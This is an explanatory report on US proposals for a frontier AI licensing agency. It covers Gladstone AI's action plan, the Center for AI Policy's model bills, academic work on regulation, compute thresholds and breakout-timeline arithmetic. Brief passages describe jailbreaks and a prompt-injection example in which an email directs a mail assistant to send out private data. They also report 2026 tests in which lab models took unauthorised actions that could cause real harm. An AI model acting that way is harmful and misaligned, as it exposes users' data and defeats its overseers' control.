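# Proposals for a US Frontier AI Systems Administration: triggers, powers, emergency authority and staffing

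## Who proposed a federal agency for frontier AI, and why

The Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA) is a proposed US federal agency that would decide whether companies may train and release frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. No such agency exists. Two small organisations proposed it within weeks of each other in early 2024. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs US officials on AI, recommended it in an action plan for the State Department. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, drafted a complete model bill for members of Congress to take up, which would create the agency under almost the same name. The two proposals define frontier AI differently.

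### Terms the proposals rely on

Both designs lean heavily on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For an ordinary language model a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

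where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are fragments of words. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, comes out at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Outside estimates for GPT-4, three years later, are near 2 × 10²⁵.

Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Very large training runs also need many specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Kraus wrote in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, CAIP's newsletter, that researchers trained one of the world's best models on two chips in 2012, and that by 2025 the top models took tens of thousands. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount that a given ability requires. Gladstone conceded, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’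 to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, that this trend could eventually make it impractical to contain advanced AI by controlling compute.

Training a model produces a file of parameters, called weights. Some companies keep the file private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish it, making the model "open-weight", so that anyone can run or modify it. An agency can order a company to switch off a model on the company's own servers, but it has no comparable way to stop copies on thousands of private machines. Edouard Harris, Gladstone's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that someone may cheaply retrain an apparently safe open model as a weapon, and "you can't take it back". The 2025 White House AI Action Plan has since encouraged open-weight models, however, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's summary, *White House Releases Action Plan Outlining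 America’s Path to Global AI Leadership*.

A permit, or licence, is permission that a company must get before it starts an activity, and the government can refuse it. A company that registers only informs the government. For example, a drug maker needs federal approval before it sells a new medicine, whereas a lobbyist only has to register. When the two FAISA proposals came out, US policy on AI relied on reporting. An executive order of October 2023 told developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but training runs of any size were legal. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

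Congress rarely writes technical detail into a statute. It sets an agency's purpose and the limits of its power, and the agency supplies the rest by rulemaking. The agency publishes a draft rule, takes public comments, responds to the significant ones and issues a final rule. That rule has the force of law, though companies can challenge it in court. The process commonly takes a year or more, which is slow for a field whose leading models change every few months.

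The closest thing the federal government has to a frontier AI regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. This Commerce Department office tests frontier models but has no general power to license them. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on staff cuts that threatened the institute, and CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned that they would badly damage the government's ability to study AI risks. Several later proposals would enlarge this office or bring in private auditors instead of creating a new agency.

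### How the State Department came to commission a plan

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who ran an AI start-up, became alarmed when GPT-3 appeared in 2020. They took it as a sign that models would keep improving as developers made them larger. They left their company and began briefing US officials in 2021. According to TIME, officials at many of the early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them.

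In late 2021 the brothers found interest at the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official and co-founder of Gladstone, briefed the bureau. In October 2022 it invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. Journalists often called the report "government-commissioned", which is accurate, but Gladstone had done much to create the demand for it.

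Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) set out the plan in *Defense in Depth*. They worked on it for thirteen months and consulted more than two hundred people in the US, British and Canadian governments, at cloud providers and AI safety organisations, and at the frontier labs, where some of the contacts were informal. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that the team had also sought out sceptics and held workshops in which government specialists on weapons of mass destruction challenged the draft recommendations.

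Gladstone delivered the report on 26 February 2024, and it became public on 11 March. The State Department did not answer TIME's questions, but an official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report. The first page carries a disclaimer that the contents are the authors' responsibility and do not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. Beall had left Gladstone by the day of publication, when he launched Americans for AI Safety, a political fundraising committee that aimed to get AI safety legislation through Congress by the end of the year. VentureBeat found the timing strange for a report that had seemed non-political.

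Gladstone made only a thirteen-page executive summary freely available and released the full report, of more than 240 pages, on request. The summary gives the order of the plan, the agency's name and its power to make rules and issue licences. The more startling details became public through people who had read the full report. TIME, which obtained a copy before publication, reported that Gladstone wanted Congress to outlaw training above a certain level of compute, to require government permission above a lower one, and to urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty. Other readers copied out the report's numerical thresholds. In the summary, Harris and colleagues present their regime as an example and expect regulators to choose and revise the figures, though many people took the thresholds for firm proposals.

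### Five lines of effort

The plan divides the work into five "lines of effort":

1. Interim safeguards. Over the first one to three years the executive branch sets up an AI Observatory to follow the field, imposes temporary rules on developers, forms an interagency task force to oversee those rules, and controls the supply chain for advanced AI, including exports.
2. Preparedness. Agencies form working groups, train their staff, agree on the warning signs of an AI emergency and write contingency plans for one.
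3. Research. The government pays for work on AI safety and security, including alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals that its developers intend, and develops technical standards.
4. Law. Congress creates FAISA and a regime of civil and criminal liability, which could include emergency powers. The horizon here is four years and more.
5. International controls. The United States seeks a treaty, an International AI Agency to verify compliance with it, and a joint regime with allies over the AI supply chain.

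Gladstone put executive action first because it doubted that legislation could keep up. It warns in the summary that events could overtake an ordinary policymaking process before the results take effect. The temporary measures are meant to give the government time to learn enough to run a permanent regulator.

The AI breakout timeline links the preparedness work to the agency. Harris and colleagues define it as the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the current state of the art. Contingency planners would first work out how much warning the government needs to respond. FAISA would then set its thresholds so that nobody outside the licensing system could reach the state of the art before the government could respond. In a worked example, Harris and colleagues aim for 18 months to a GPT-4 equivalent under worst-case assumptions. They write that some of their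 recommendations may be flawed, and that existing offices could in some cases take over functions that the plan assigns to a new body.

### The Center for AI Policy and its two bills

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) opened in 2023 and registered its first lobbyist that December. It drafted a bill to create an agency like the one Gladstone had described, and posted a notice about it on 11 March 2024, the day the Gladstone plan became public. The notice, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), says the bill "corresponds to Line of Effort 4" of the plan. CAIP praised Gladstone's work but added that it did not necessarily agree with every suggestion. The two proposed agencies share a name and a purpose but differ on which systems need permission.

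The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) formally launched the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 on 9 April. Its press release, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, risk levels for AI systems, a permit requirement, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, emergency powers and whistleblower protection. No member of Congress had sponsored the bill. By Green-Lowe's count, CAIP had already held about 80 meetings on Capitol Hill to discuss it, and four briefings for congressional staff. Some sympathisers feared that launching the bill so publicly without a sponsor would make the whole cause look weak.

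The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 replaced the first text. Kraus summarised it as independent verification, security requirements for hardware and a dedicated federal oversight body. A former CAIP employee, in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (September 2025), described the group's model legislation as a licensing regime in which independent auditors would evaluate the systems. The design therefore still included a federal regulator, but outsiders would do much of the checking. Neither bill became law.

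CAIP closed before it could push for the second one. In 2025 Green-Lowe wrote in a published appeal that the organisation would have to shut within 30 days unless it found new money. Around the middle of the year, the group announced in its newsletter that it was closing after two years for lack of funding, though it had some hope that new donors would rescue it. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* also reported the news. By September the former employee was writing that CAIP "is no more".

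That account attributes the failure to both CAIP and its funders. CAIP had hired too quickly and lacked technical expertise, and two founding members left early over disagreements about direction. The author also blames funders for preferring research to lobbying. One would expect that complaint from someone in that position, but the admissions about CAIP's own mistakes make the account more credible. CAIP staff had held 406 meetings with congressional staff over the two years. In three cases, offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, one of which widened the powers of a safety office. The author says "we don't really know" the overall effect. The author knew of no other advocacy group then drafting legislation as ambitious.

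### The argument from competition, and the dispute over evidence

Gladstone and CAIP both base their case on the labs' incentives. The first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms people across all economically important work, may collect most of the resulting profit, so every lab has a strong reason to build larger models quickly. Safety work brings no comparable return. A lab that spends six months on it bears the whole cost and may lose its lead, while much of the benefit goes to the public, who would also suffer most of the damage in a catastrophe. On this view, good intentions inside a lab do not solve the problem, because a careful company can still lose to a less careful competitor. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that competition reduces the margin that labs might otherwise invest in safety, and Green-Lowe said at the launch of the 2024 bill that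 private companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully".

The other half of the case was that in 2024 no federal statute required a general review of a frontier model before its developer trained or released it. A court might award damages after an accident, but damages are a poor remedy for irreversible harm. In a June 2024 guide for Congress, Gladstone AI (2024) argued that labs usually work backward, training a powerful model before finding out what it can do. It said developers should instead demonstrate with high confidence that a model will be safe and secure before they start developing it. But Gladstone also pointed out the limits of current evaluations, and it is hard to see how developers could meet this standard for an unbuilt model if nobody can reliably test a finished one. Read strictly, the standard would have stopped frontier training until the science improved.

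Few critics deny that competition can lead companies to neglect costs that fall on others. It is harder to establish how large the danger from AI is, and this matters because the same reasoning applies to any industry that can hurt bystanders, yet most industries do not need a licence for each new product. In early 2024 the evidence was thin. VentureBeat noted that no AI system could yet fully carry out the attacks Gladstone described. Surveys measured opinion, which was fairly moderate. In a 2022 AI Impacts poll of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe (Fortune, 2026). David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) that there was "a lot of hype" around the subject but also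 a lot of real threats.

Gladstone's distinctive contribution was its access to people inside the labs. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* covered their worries. One commentator who studied the plan at length, and already shared most of its conclusions, thought Gladstone wasted this access. Its account of unprepared labs rested on remarks from about three anonymous people out of some two hundred, and a sceptic could reasonably assume that these were the three most worried people Gladstone had met. Gladstone did not report what share of interviewees thought their own lab unprepared, which might have persuaded an undecided reader. He also complained that Gladstone had not answered what he considered the best arguments against regulation, that government tends to regulate badly and that large companies learn to bend rules to their own advantage. He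 still favoured intervention, with much higher compute thresholds.

Gladstone defends its proposal by arguing that the worst outcomes are irreversible, so the government should leave a wide margin of safety and act before the danger is proven. That reasoning supports some precaution but does not establish how much, and a ban on training above a ceiling goes much further than a duty to report. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME in 2024 that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt such a ban without some outside shock.

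Fortune reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated cyber capability tests in which their models had taken unauthorised actions that caused, or could have caused, real harm. These incidents are harder to dismiss than the three anonymous remarks available in 2024, because the companies themselves were investigating them. The models acted during testing, so a review limited to public release could have come too late. Gladstone and CAIP both wanted the government involved during development.

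## What academic proposals say a frontier AI regulator must do

Before Gladstone and CAIP drafted their agencies, academics had already argued that government should be involved while a model is still in development. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 others, made the fullest case. Several of the authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, companies that such a regulator would oversee, and others worked for universities and think tanks. They note that not all of them agree with every claim. The paper describes the work that some part of government would have to do, but it doesn't draft a statute or choose an agency. Later authors have mostly argued about who should do that work and in what order.

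### Why frontier models need rules of their own

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier model might help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, or deceive the people trying to control it.

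The definition covers models that "could" be dangerous because developers would have to take many of the recommended precautions before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. It leaves out narrow systems, even lethal ones. Researchers once set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules and got more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The authors think more targeted laws can deal with someone who builds such a system for that purpose, since that person intends the harm or can foresee it.

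They admit that their definition is too vague for a statute. Some of them would have preferred to cover any attempt to push general capabilities past the state of the art, so that the regulator wouldn't have to judge the danger first. They suggest a compute threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, as a rough initial filter.

Three features of frontier AI models make them hard to regulate, one of which Anderljung and colleagues call the unexpected capabilities problem. A language model's average error falls smoothly as its developer adds data and compute, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, can appear abruptly. Other researchers call these jumps a mirage created by scoring each answer as simply right or wrong. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since people want to know how often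 a self-driving car crashes. They add that a smoother measure helps with forecasting only if somebody knows in advance which measure to use. This second point seems right, and it affects a regulator most.

A model's capabilities also change after release. Users discovered that models often solve problems better when told to reason step by step, and a model can do more once someone connects it to a search engine or retrains it on specialist data. A test before release therefore cannot establish what people will be able to do with the model a year later.

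The deployment safety problem is that a developer may know about a dangerous ability and still be unable to keep users away from it. Users find wordings, called jailbreaks, that get round a model's training to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can also hide instructions in text the model will read, such as an email that tells a mail assistant to send out its owner's private data. The developer often cannot see the context that makes a use harmful. For example, an advertiser and a propagandist may ask for much the same paragraph.

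The proliferation problem arises because far more people can afford to use an advanced model than to create one. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create. Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week people had posted them on public websites. The next month a Stanford team spent less than $600 retraining LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later research suggests that such imitations fall short of the original. Thieves could also take a model's weights before its developer releases it.

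Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation has to cover development, release and what happens after release. They think rules for particular sectors, such as medicine or policing, are useful but will miss some of the worst cases, because criminals and hostile governments do not submit to sector regulators.

### Standards, visibility and compliance

The paper divides the regulator's work into three building blocks. The first is setting standards, because a regulator can't enforce a requirement until someone has written it. Developers would try out safety practices with academics and civil society groups. The practices that worked would become national and international standards, and eventually legal requirements. The government can speed this up by funding research on test methods and by requiring evidence of safety when it buys AI systems. In 2023 there was no comprehensive set of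 tests for dangerous capabilities, so the work on standards had barely begun.

The regulator also needs visibility, meaning reliable information about who is building which models and what precautions they are taking. Companies could volunteer the information, or the law could require reports and audits and protect employees who disclose safety problems. A government file on every frontier model would be an attractive target for spies. The authors therefore want the regulator to collect only what it clearly needs, limit how long it keeps the material and let few people see it.

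The last block is compliance. A company can certify itself, but the authors expect this to be insufficient for frontier models. A stronger option is to let a supervisory authority demand documents, inspect sites and punish violations. It could name offenders publicly, fine them or shut them out of the market, much as US securities law allows regulators to bar individuals from serving as company directors. Such a supervisor acts after a company has broken a rule, whereas a licensing authority checks compliance beforehand.

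A government can have one block without the others. According to the Hoover Institution, a US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework under which labs share models with federal evaluators, and explicitly ruled out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. The government gains some visibility as long as the labs cooperate, but no new power to stop a release.

### The proposed minimum standards

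Anderljung and colleagues suggest four duties as a starting point. One is that a developer should assess each model, during training and immediately afterwards, for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. The danger is relative to what people can already do without the model, so a model that repeats easily found instructions for a weapon adds little.

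Outside experts should examine the model as well, with enough access, time and money to do it properly, since a shallow audit can create false confidence. The results should then determine how the developer releases the model, and the authors sketch a scheme with four outcomes:

| Result of the assessment | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Releases it without extra frontier restrictions |
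| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but produces no new insights | Restricts transfers of the weights to high-risk parties and monitors closely, perhaps for 12 months |
| Severe risk, with some safe uses | An assistant that helps to design vaccines but could also predict pathogens that escape them | Adds safeguards such as customer identity checks, limits on retraining and bans on some uses |
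| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Withholds the model, protects it from theft and considers deleting it |

Finally, the developer should keep monitoring the model after release. It might repeat a lighter assessment every three months and before each large update. It should also be able to withdraw the model quickly, so the paper proposes delaying open release of frontier models until open release appears safe. The paper also lists practices that might suit only frontier models, such as avoiding large jumps in compute beyond the biggest model already known to be safe, and using small-scale experiments to predict the results of a full training run.

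The weak point of the scheme is the row for uncertainty. Tests can't rule out a capability that nobody has yet found a way to bring out, so a cautious assessor could place almost every new frontier model in that row, while a less cautious one under pressure to ship could read the same evidence as "no severe risk". The scheme needs someone other than the developer to settle such cases.

### How far the authors go towards licensing

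Anderljung and colleagues are fairly firm that self-regulation will not be enough and that the government will have to intervene. But they consider licensing "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could impose excessive burdens. Their position on licensing is much more cautious than Gladstone's plan or CAIP's 2024 bill.

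If the government adopted licences, it could require one for wide release, as it does for medicines. The authors doubt that this would suffice for the most dangerous models. Someone could steal a model before release, and staff may already be using it inside the company. Some developers may never release a model, and instead use it to create other products. A licence to develop models could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each training run. The US already has similar rules for builders of experimental aircraft, who need a special certificate before testing them, and for laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens, which must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

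The paper acknowledges several drawbacks. Early rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology. Compliance costs could slow innovation, including safety research, and a licence could concentrate power in the few companies that hold one. Officials who depend on industry for expertise may come to share its outlook. A government could abuse its control over AI for narrow political ends, or gradually expand its list of dangerous capabilities. Companies might also move abroad, which the paper suggests countering by applying the rules to any model that people in the country can use.

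Their remedies include subsidies for smaller developers, a waiting period before former regulators may work for the companies they oversaw, and powers to act against companies that abuse their market dominance. They describe most of these in a sentence or two, and don't specify which agency should hold the power or what should restrain it.

In 2023 they judged that no deployed foundation model yet appeared to pose severe risks as they defined them, but that judgement is now three years old. The 2026 testing incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic strengthen the case for oversight before release, but not necessarily for licensing, since a supervisor with inspectors and the power to halt a test might have been as effective as a licence requirement.

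### When to write principles and when to write rules

An official who grants licences needs criteria for granting them. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) ask how detailed such criteria should be, though they take no position on licensing. A rule prescribes specific conduct, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour. A principle states an aim and leaves people to decide how to meet it, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. For AI, a principle might be that frontier systems "should be safe and secure", while a rule might prescribe the exact protocol for testing them.

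Rules give companies certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to follow the wording without serving the purpose, or to cheat. Volkswagen, for instance, designed cars to pass laboratory emissions tests while polluting far more on the road. Principles adapt better, but they leave a company unsure whether it has complied and give officials more room to be arbitrary.

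Schuett and colleagues suggest asking how well anyone understands the risk, whether anyone knows what conduct would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty and how far their interests match the public's. The answers limit how specific a requirement should be. To decide whether Congress, the agency or a standards body should fill in the detail, they suggest asking which of them has the expertise, can update the text quickly and has the right incentives.

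They apply this to nine safety practices from a UK government paper. For most, including model testing, they recommend fairly abstract requirements for now. Getting a model to show everything it can do still depends more on skill and judgment than on established methods. The best techniques differ from one model to the next, and the developer's own staff usually know them best. A government testing protocol could also soon be obsolete. Reporting requirements are easier to specify, because officials can already list the kinds of information they want.

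The authors would therefore start with broad principles, close supervision and an urgent effort to hire and train regulators, then add more rules as good practice becomes clear. A developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. Officials would judge it, demand changes where it fell short, and perhaps keep permanent desks in the developers' offices.

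Much of this depends on the openly stated assumption that regulators are better at assessing a company's safety practices than at designing those practices themselves. This is often true, just as a referee can find an error in a proof without being able to write the proof. The assumption is less convincing where the science does not yet exist. Officials who do not know which tests would reveal a dangerous capability will struggle to tell whether a company ran the right ones, and wrongly approving a model would give it an undeserved official endorsement.

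The paper also concedes that the companies' poor incentives could undermine either approach, because a company that cuts corners may exploit a vague principle or the loopholes in a detailed rule. US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction from the one the paper recommends. It began with detailed rules and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island. However, early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the technology had come out of the military, whereas AI regulators start with less knowledge than the companies.

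Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a policy paper that favours common risk thresholds for all labs, points out that before the 2008 crisis banks wrote the disaster scenarios for their own stress tests. Afterwards the Federal Reserve wrote the scenarios, and the banks ran them on their own models. As a similar compromise, an AI regulator could specify the dangers that every lab must test for and leave the methods to the labs, though someone would still have to check that the methods were sound.

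### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed giving much of this work to private regulators, which could be businesses or non-profits. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license several of these regulators. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of them. That regulator would set detailed requirements and enforce them, using whatever tools it had developed, and the government would check that it was achieving the required outcomes. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, later co-wrote the 2023 white paper, and Jack Clark went on to co-found Anthropic.

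The government sets one standard for how well all the private regulators must serve the public, so they compete on things like cost and convenience. Proponents hope this competition will draw money and talent into inventing better methods of oversight. A government department with fixed salaries may be unable to attract that money and talent.

Under this design, the government needs to know less about individual models than if it issued permits itself. But it must be able to measure outcomes, and it must decide which private regulators may keep their licences. This could work well for frequent harms that officials can count, such as crashes of self-driving cars. It is much harder for a catastrophe that has never happened. After ten years without one, the government still could not tell whether a private regulator had been strict or merely lucky, and meanwhile AI companies would have a reason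 to choose a lenient one. Before 2008, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies rated many of those securities too highly. Hadfield and Clark accept in the longer *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which they have since revised to cover events up to 2025, that the approach will not work in all circumstances, but they still urge governments to adopt it quickly as one of their options.

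Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on technology policy, adapted the idea by proposing licensed private standards bodies, mainly to deal with legal liability when customers misuse a model. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a forum post that summarises his plan, the government would periodically review the bodies' licences, and Ball expects a different regime to replace this one once the transition to advanced AI has settled down. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, shares Ball's general outlook but sees limits to the plan for transformative AI systems and for a world where governments treat AI as a national security matter.

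A proposal in Lawfare would create a single self-regulatory organisation that all frontier developers must obey, which would prevent regulators from competing and companies from choosing the most lenient one. Its rules would have the force of law, and a company could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. However, companies would have only one body to capture, and the proposal relies on careful design of the organisation's governance to prevent this.

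### Whether a government could run any of these regimes

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford ask whether the four most common proposals (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) are technically and institutionally feasible. They think that laws, like AI systems, can fail to achieve their makers' goals. A law may fail to fix the harm that prompted it, make the harm worse or create a new one. They observe that computer scientists' proposals may be illegal and lawyers' may be technically impossible.

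*AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief, criticises licensing. Licensing requires a dedicated agency, criteria for who may hold a licence and standards for evaluating models before they reach the market, which would take months, if not years, to put in place. At worst, the burden would fall most heavily on developers with few resources, which would impede useful safety research and leave the market to a handful of rich companies.

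A high compute threshold partly answers the objection that regulation would burden small developers. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that the models that use the most compute cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a rule aimed at them would automatically exempt smaller firms. Such a rule would still burden companies just large enough to challenge the leaders.

The Stanford team thinks the other regimes face these difficulties too. A registry is of little use if officials cannot define which models belong in it, and an auditor needs a standard to audit against. Disclosure protects no one if nobody in government can interpret it. The safety cases that Schuett and colleagues favour would also need expert readers.

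Still, feasibility is partly a matter of money and time, and Guha and colleagues conclude that the federal government can reduce the problem by designing a regime with these constraints in mind. On this they are close to Anderljung and colleagues, who also want standards and expertise in place before strict enforcement. Gladstone would disagree with both about how long the country can wait. If dangerous models arrive before the agency can evaluate them, the government must either let through models it does not understand or restrict them, as Gladstone would. Guha and colleagues are more worried about the damage a hurried regime could do, but their feasibility argument cannot establish which mistake would do more harm.

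### Regulating the company instead of the model

Anderljung and colleagues note in a footnote that the government could license either an activity or the entity that carries it out. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) base their proposal on the second option in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Policymakers had been debating whether to regulate AI models or their uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier AI statutes to cover large developers as organisations. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and it does not state government policy.

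Changes in how developers improve their models strengthen the case for this. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), reliance on ever larger initial training runs had made regulation easier, because officials could track the chips and energy a company needed and roughly predict how capable its next model would be. If more of the improvement comes from later training, or from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, officials can infer less from the size of the first run. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues had listed the continuing need for large resources as one of their uncertain assumptions.

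A company-based regulator would need to know how a developer protects its weights, tests its models and supervises its staff's use of them. It would decide whether the organisation as a whole is fit to do the work, much as a bank regulator does, and its rules could cover systems that the company uses internally and never sells. But it could approve a well-run company that then trains one model recklessly, or overlook a small firm that develops a dangerous capability cheaply. A government that licensed companies might therefore also want to keep some checks on individual models.

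## Which AI systems would need government permission

A licensing regulator needs a trigger, which is a test for which systems or companies require a licence. The trigger has to apply early, because Gladstone and CAIP both want officials involved before training ends. It also has to be clear enough for developers to know in advance whether the rules cover them. The two groups use different combinations of training compute, test scores, dangerous abilities and money. A third proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would turn the US AI Safety Institute into an independent licensing agency. It comes from ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants to prohibit superintelligent AI.

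| Design | What brings a system under the rules | What brings heavier control | How the line can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone's example tiers (2024) | 10²³ FLOP (Tier 2) | 10²⁴ FLOP or 70% on the MMLU test (Tier 3); no development from 10²⁵ FLOP (Tier 4) | Up or down |
| CAIP's 2024 model bill | 10²⁴ FLOP (Tier 2) | A dangerous or near-frontier capability, or 80% on a listed benchmark (Tier 3); a stricter Tier 4 | The yearly review only tightens |
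| CAIP's 2025 model bill | A large general-purpose system whose developer spends at least $1 billion on training | The same line | A fixed sum, so prices move it |
| ControlAI | 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run; 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for a data centre | A ban on certain abilities at any size | A board decides |

### Gladstone's example tiers

Gladstone's full report sorts AI models into four tiers by training compute, according to figures that readers copied from it. Tier 1 covers models below 10²³ FLOP, about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Tier 2 covers 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, Tier 3 covers 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, and Tier 4 covers anything larger. Gladstone would ban the development of Tier 4 models for the time being because it judged the risk of losing control of them too high.

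Developers would have to test Tier 2 models on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A model that scored 70 percent would also move to Tier 3. Random guessing earns about 25 percent, and OpenAI reported 70 percent for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. A company could also choose to enter Tier 3, accepting the tier's controls in return for protection from strict liability, which would require it to pay for harm even if it had been careful.

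Gladstone describes a leak of a Tier 3 model's weights as irreversible and a possible danger to national security. GPT-3.5 would fall well inside Tier 3, based on outside estimates that its training took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In December 2023, two months before Gladstone delivered its report, the French company Mistral published the weights of a model that it said matched GPT-3.5 on most tests. The example tiers would therefore have restricted models about as capable as one that anyone could already download.

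Edouard Harris, the plan's lead author, responded in an online comment to criticism of the figures. He wrote that they are all illustrations, not recommendations, and show how an agency could calculate a consistent set of thresholds from the plan's principles. Gladstone avoided firm numbers because the field changes so quickly that any figure could soon be out of date. The critic accepted the correction but replied that people will treat any printed number as a proposal, so an author should print the numbers he would choose.

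Harris describes the plan correctly, but the figures follow from a goal that Gladstone chose. A reader who thinks they are too low has to reject either that goal or the assumptions used to calculate them.

TIME, however, described the example as a ban starting just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, so models of that size would remain legal. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the Tier 4 line. OpenAI has never published the figure, and Gladstone may have worked from a lower one. Depending on which threshold is correct, the example would either freeze the field at its early 2024 level or forbid the development of models that millions of people were already using.

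### The breakout timeline

Gladstone wants the breakout timeline to be long enough. In the example Harris and colleagues give, this means that training a GPT-4 equivalent from scratch would take 18 months under worst-case assumptions. The term "breakout" comes from nuclear policy, where breakout time is how long a country would need to produce the material for one bomb.

A rough calculation, which is not Gladstone's, shows what the target implies for hardware. The greatest computing speed that an actor outside the licensing system could have is

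permitted speed = training compute of the target model ÷ required warning time

Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, so the permitted speed for a model that takes 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip of 2024, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a training run might use 40 percent of it. The limit is therefore roughly 1,100 chips, which would cost a little over $30 million at around $30,000 each.

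Large companies were far beyond this. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. If Meta had been able to run them all on one job at the same utilisation, it could have repeated GPT-4's training in under two days.

In the worst case, where the actor knows a method that needs only a third of the compute, the limit would fall from 1,100 chips to about 370. A permitted cluster of 1,100 H100s would also pass Gladstone's Tier 2 line within three days and its Tier 3 line within four weeks, so an agency that received quarterly reports might hear about these smaller runs only after they had finished.

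The result also depends on which model the agency uses as its yardstick. Gladstone defines the timeline by the current state of the art. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. To get eighteen months' warning of a model that size, the agency could allow about 27,000 H100s outside the licensing system. This allowance would shrink every year as algorithms improve if regulators kept GPT-4 as the yardstick, but would grow if they updated the yardstick to follow the frontier.

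Whether the threshold for permission should be fixed or move with the frontier depends on which risk the government wants to prevent. A model that can help someone make a weapon is no safer once the leading labs have better ones. If the concern is that an unlicensed group might overtake the licensed labs, a model's distance from the frontier matters more.

### The two CAIP bills

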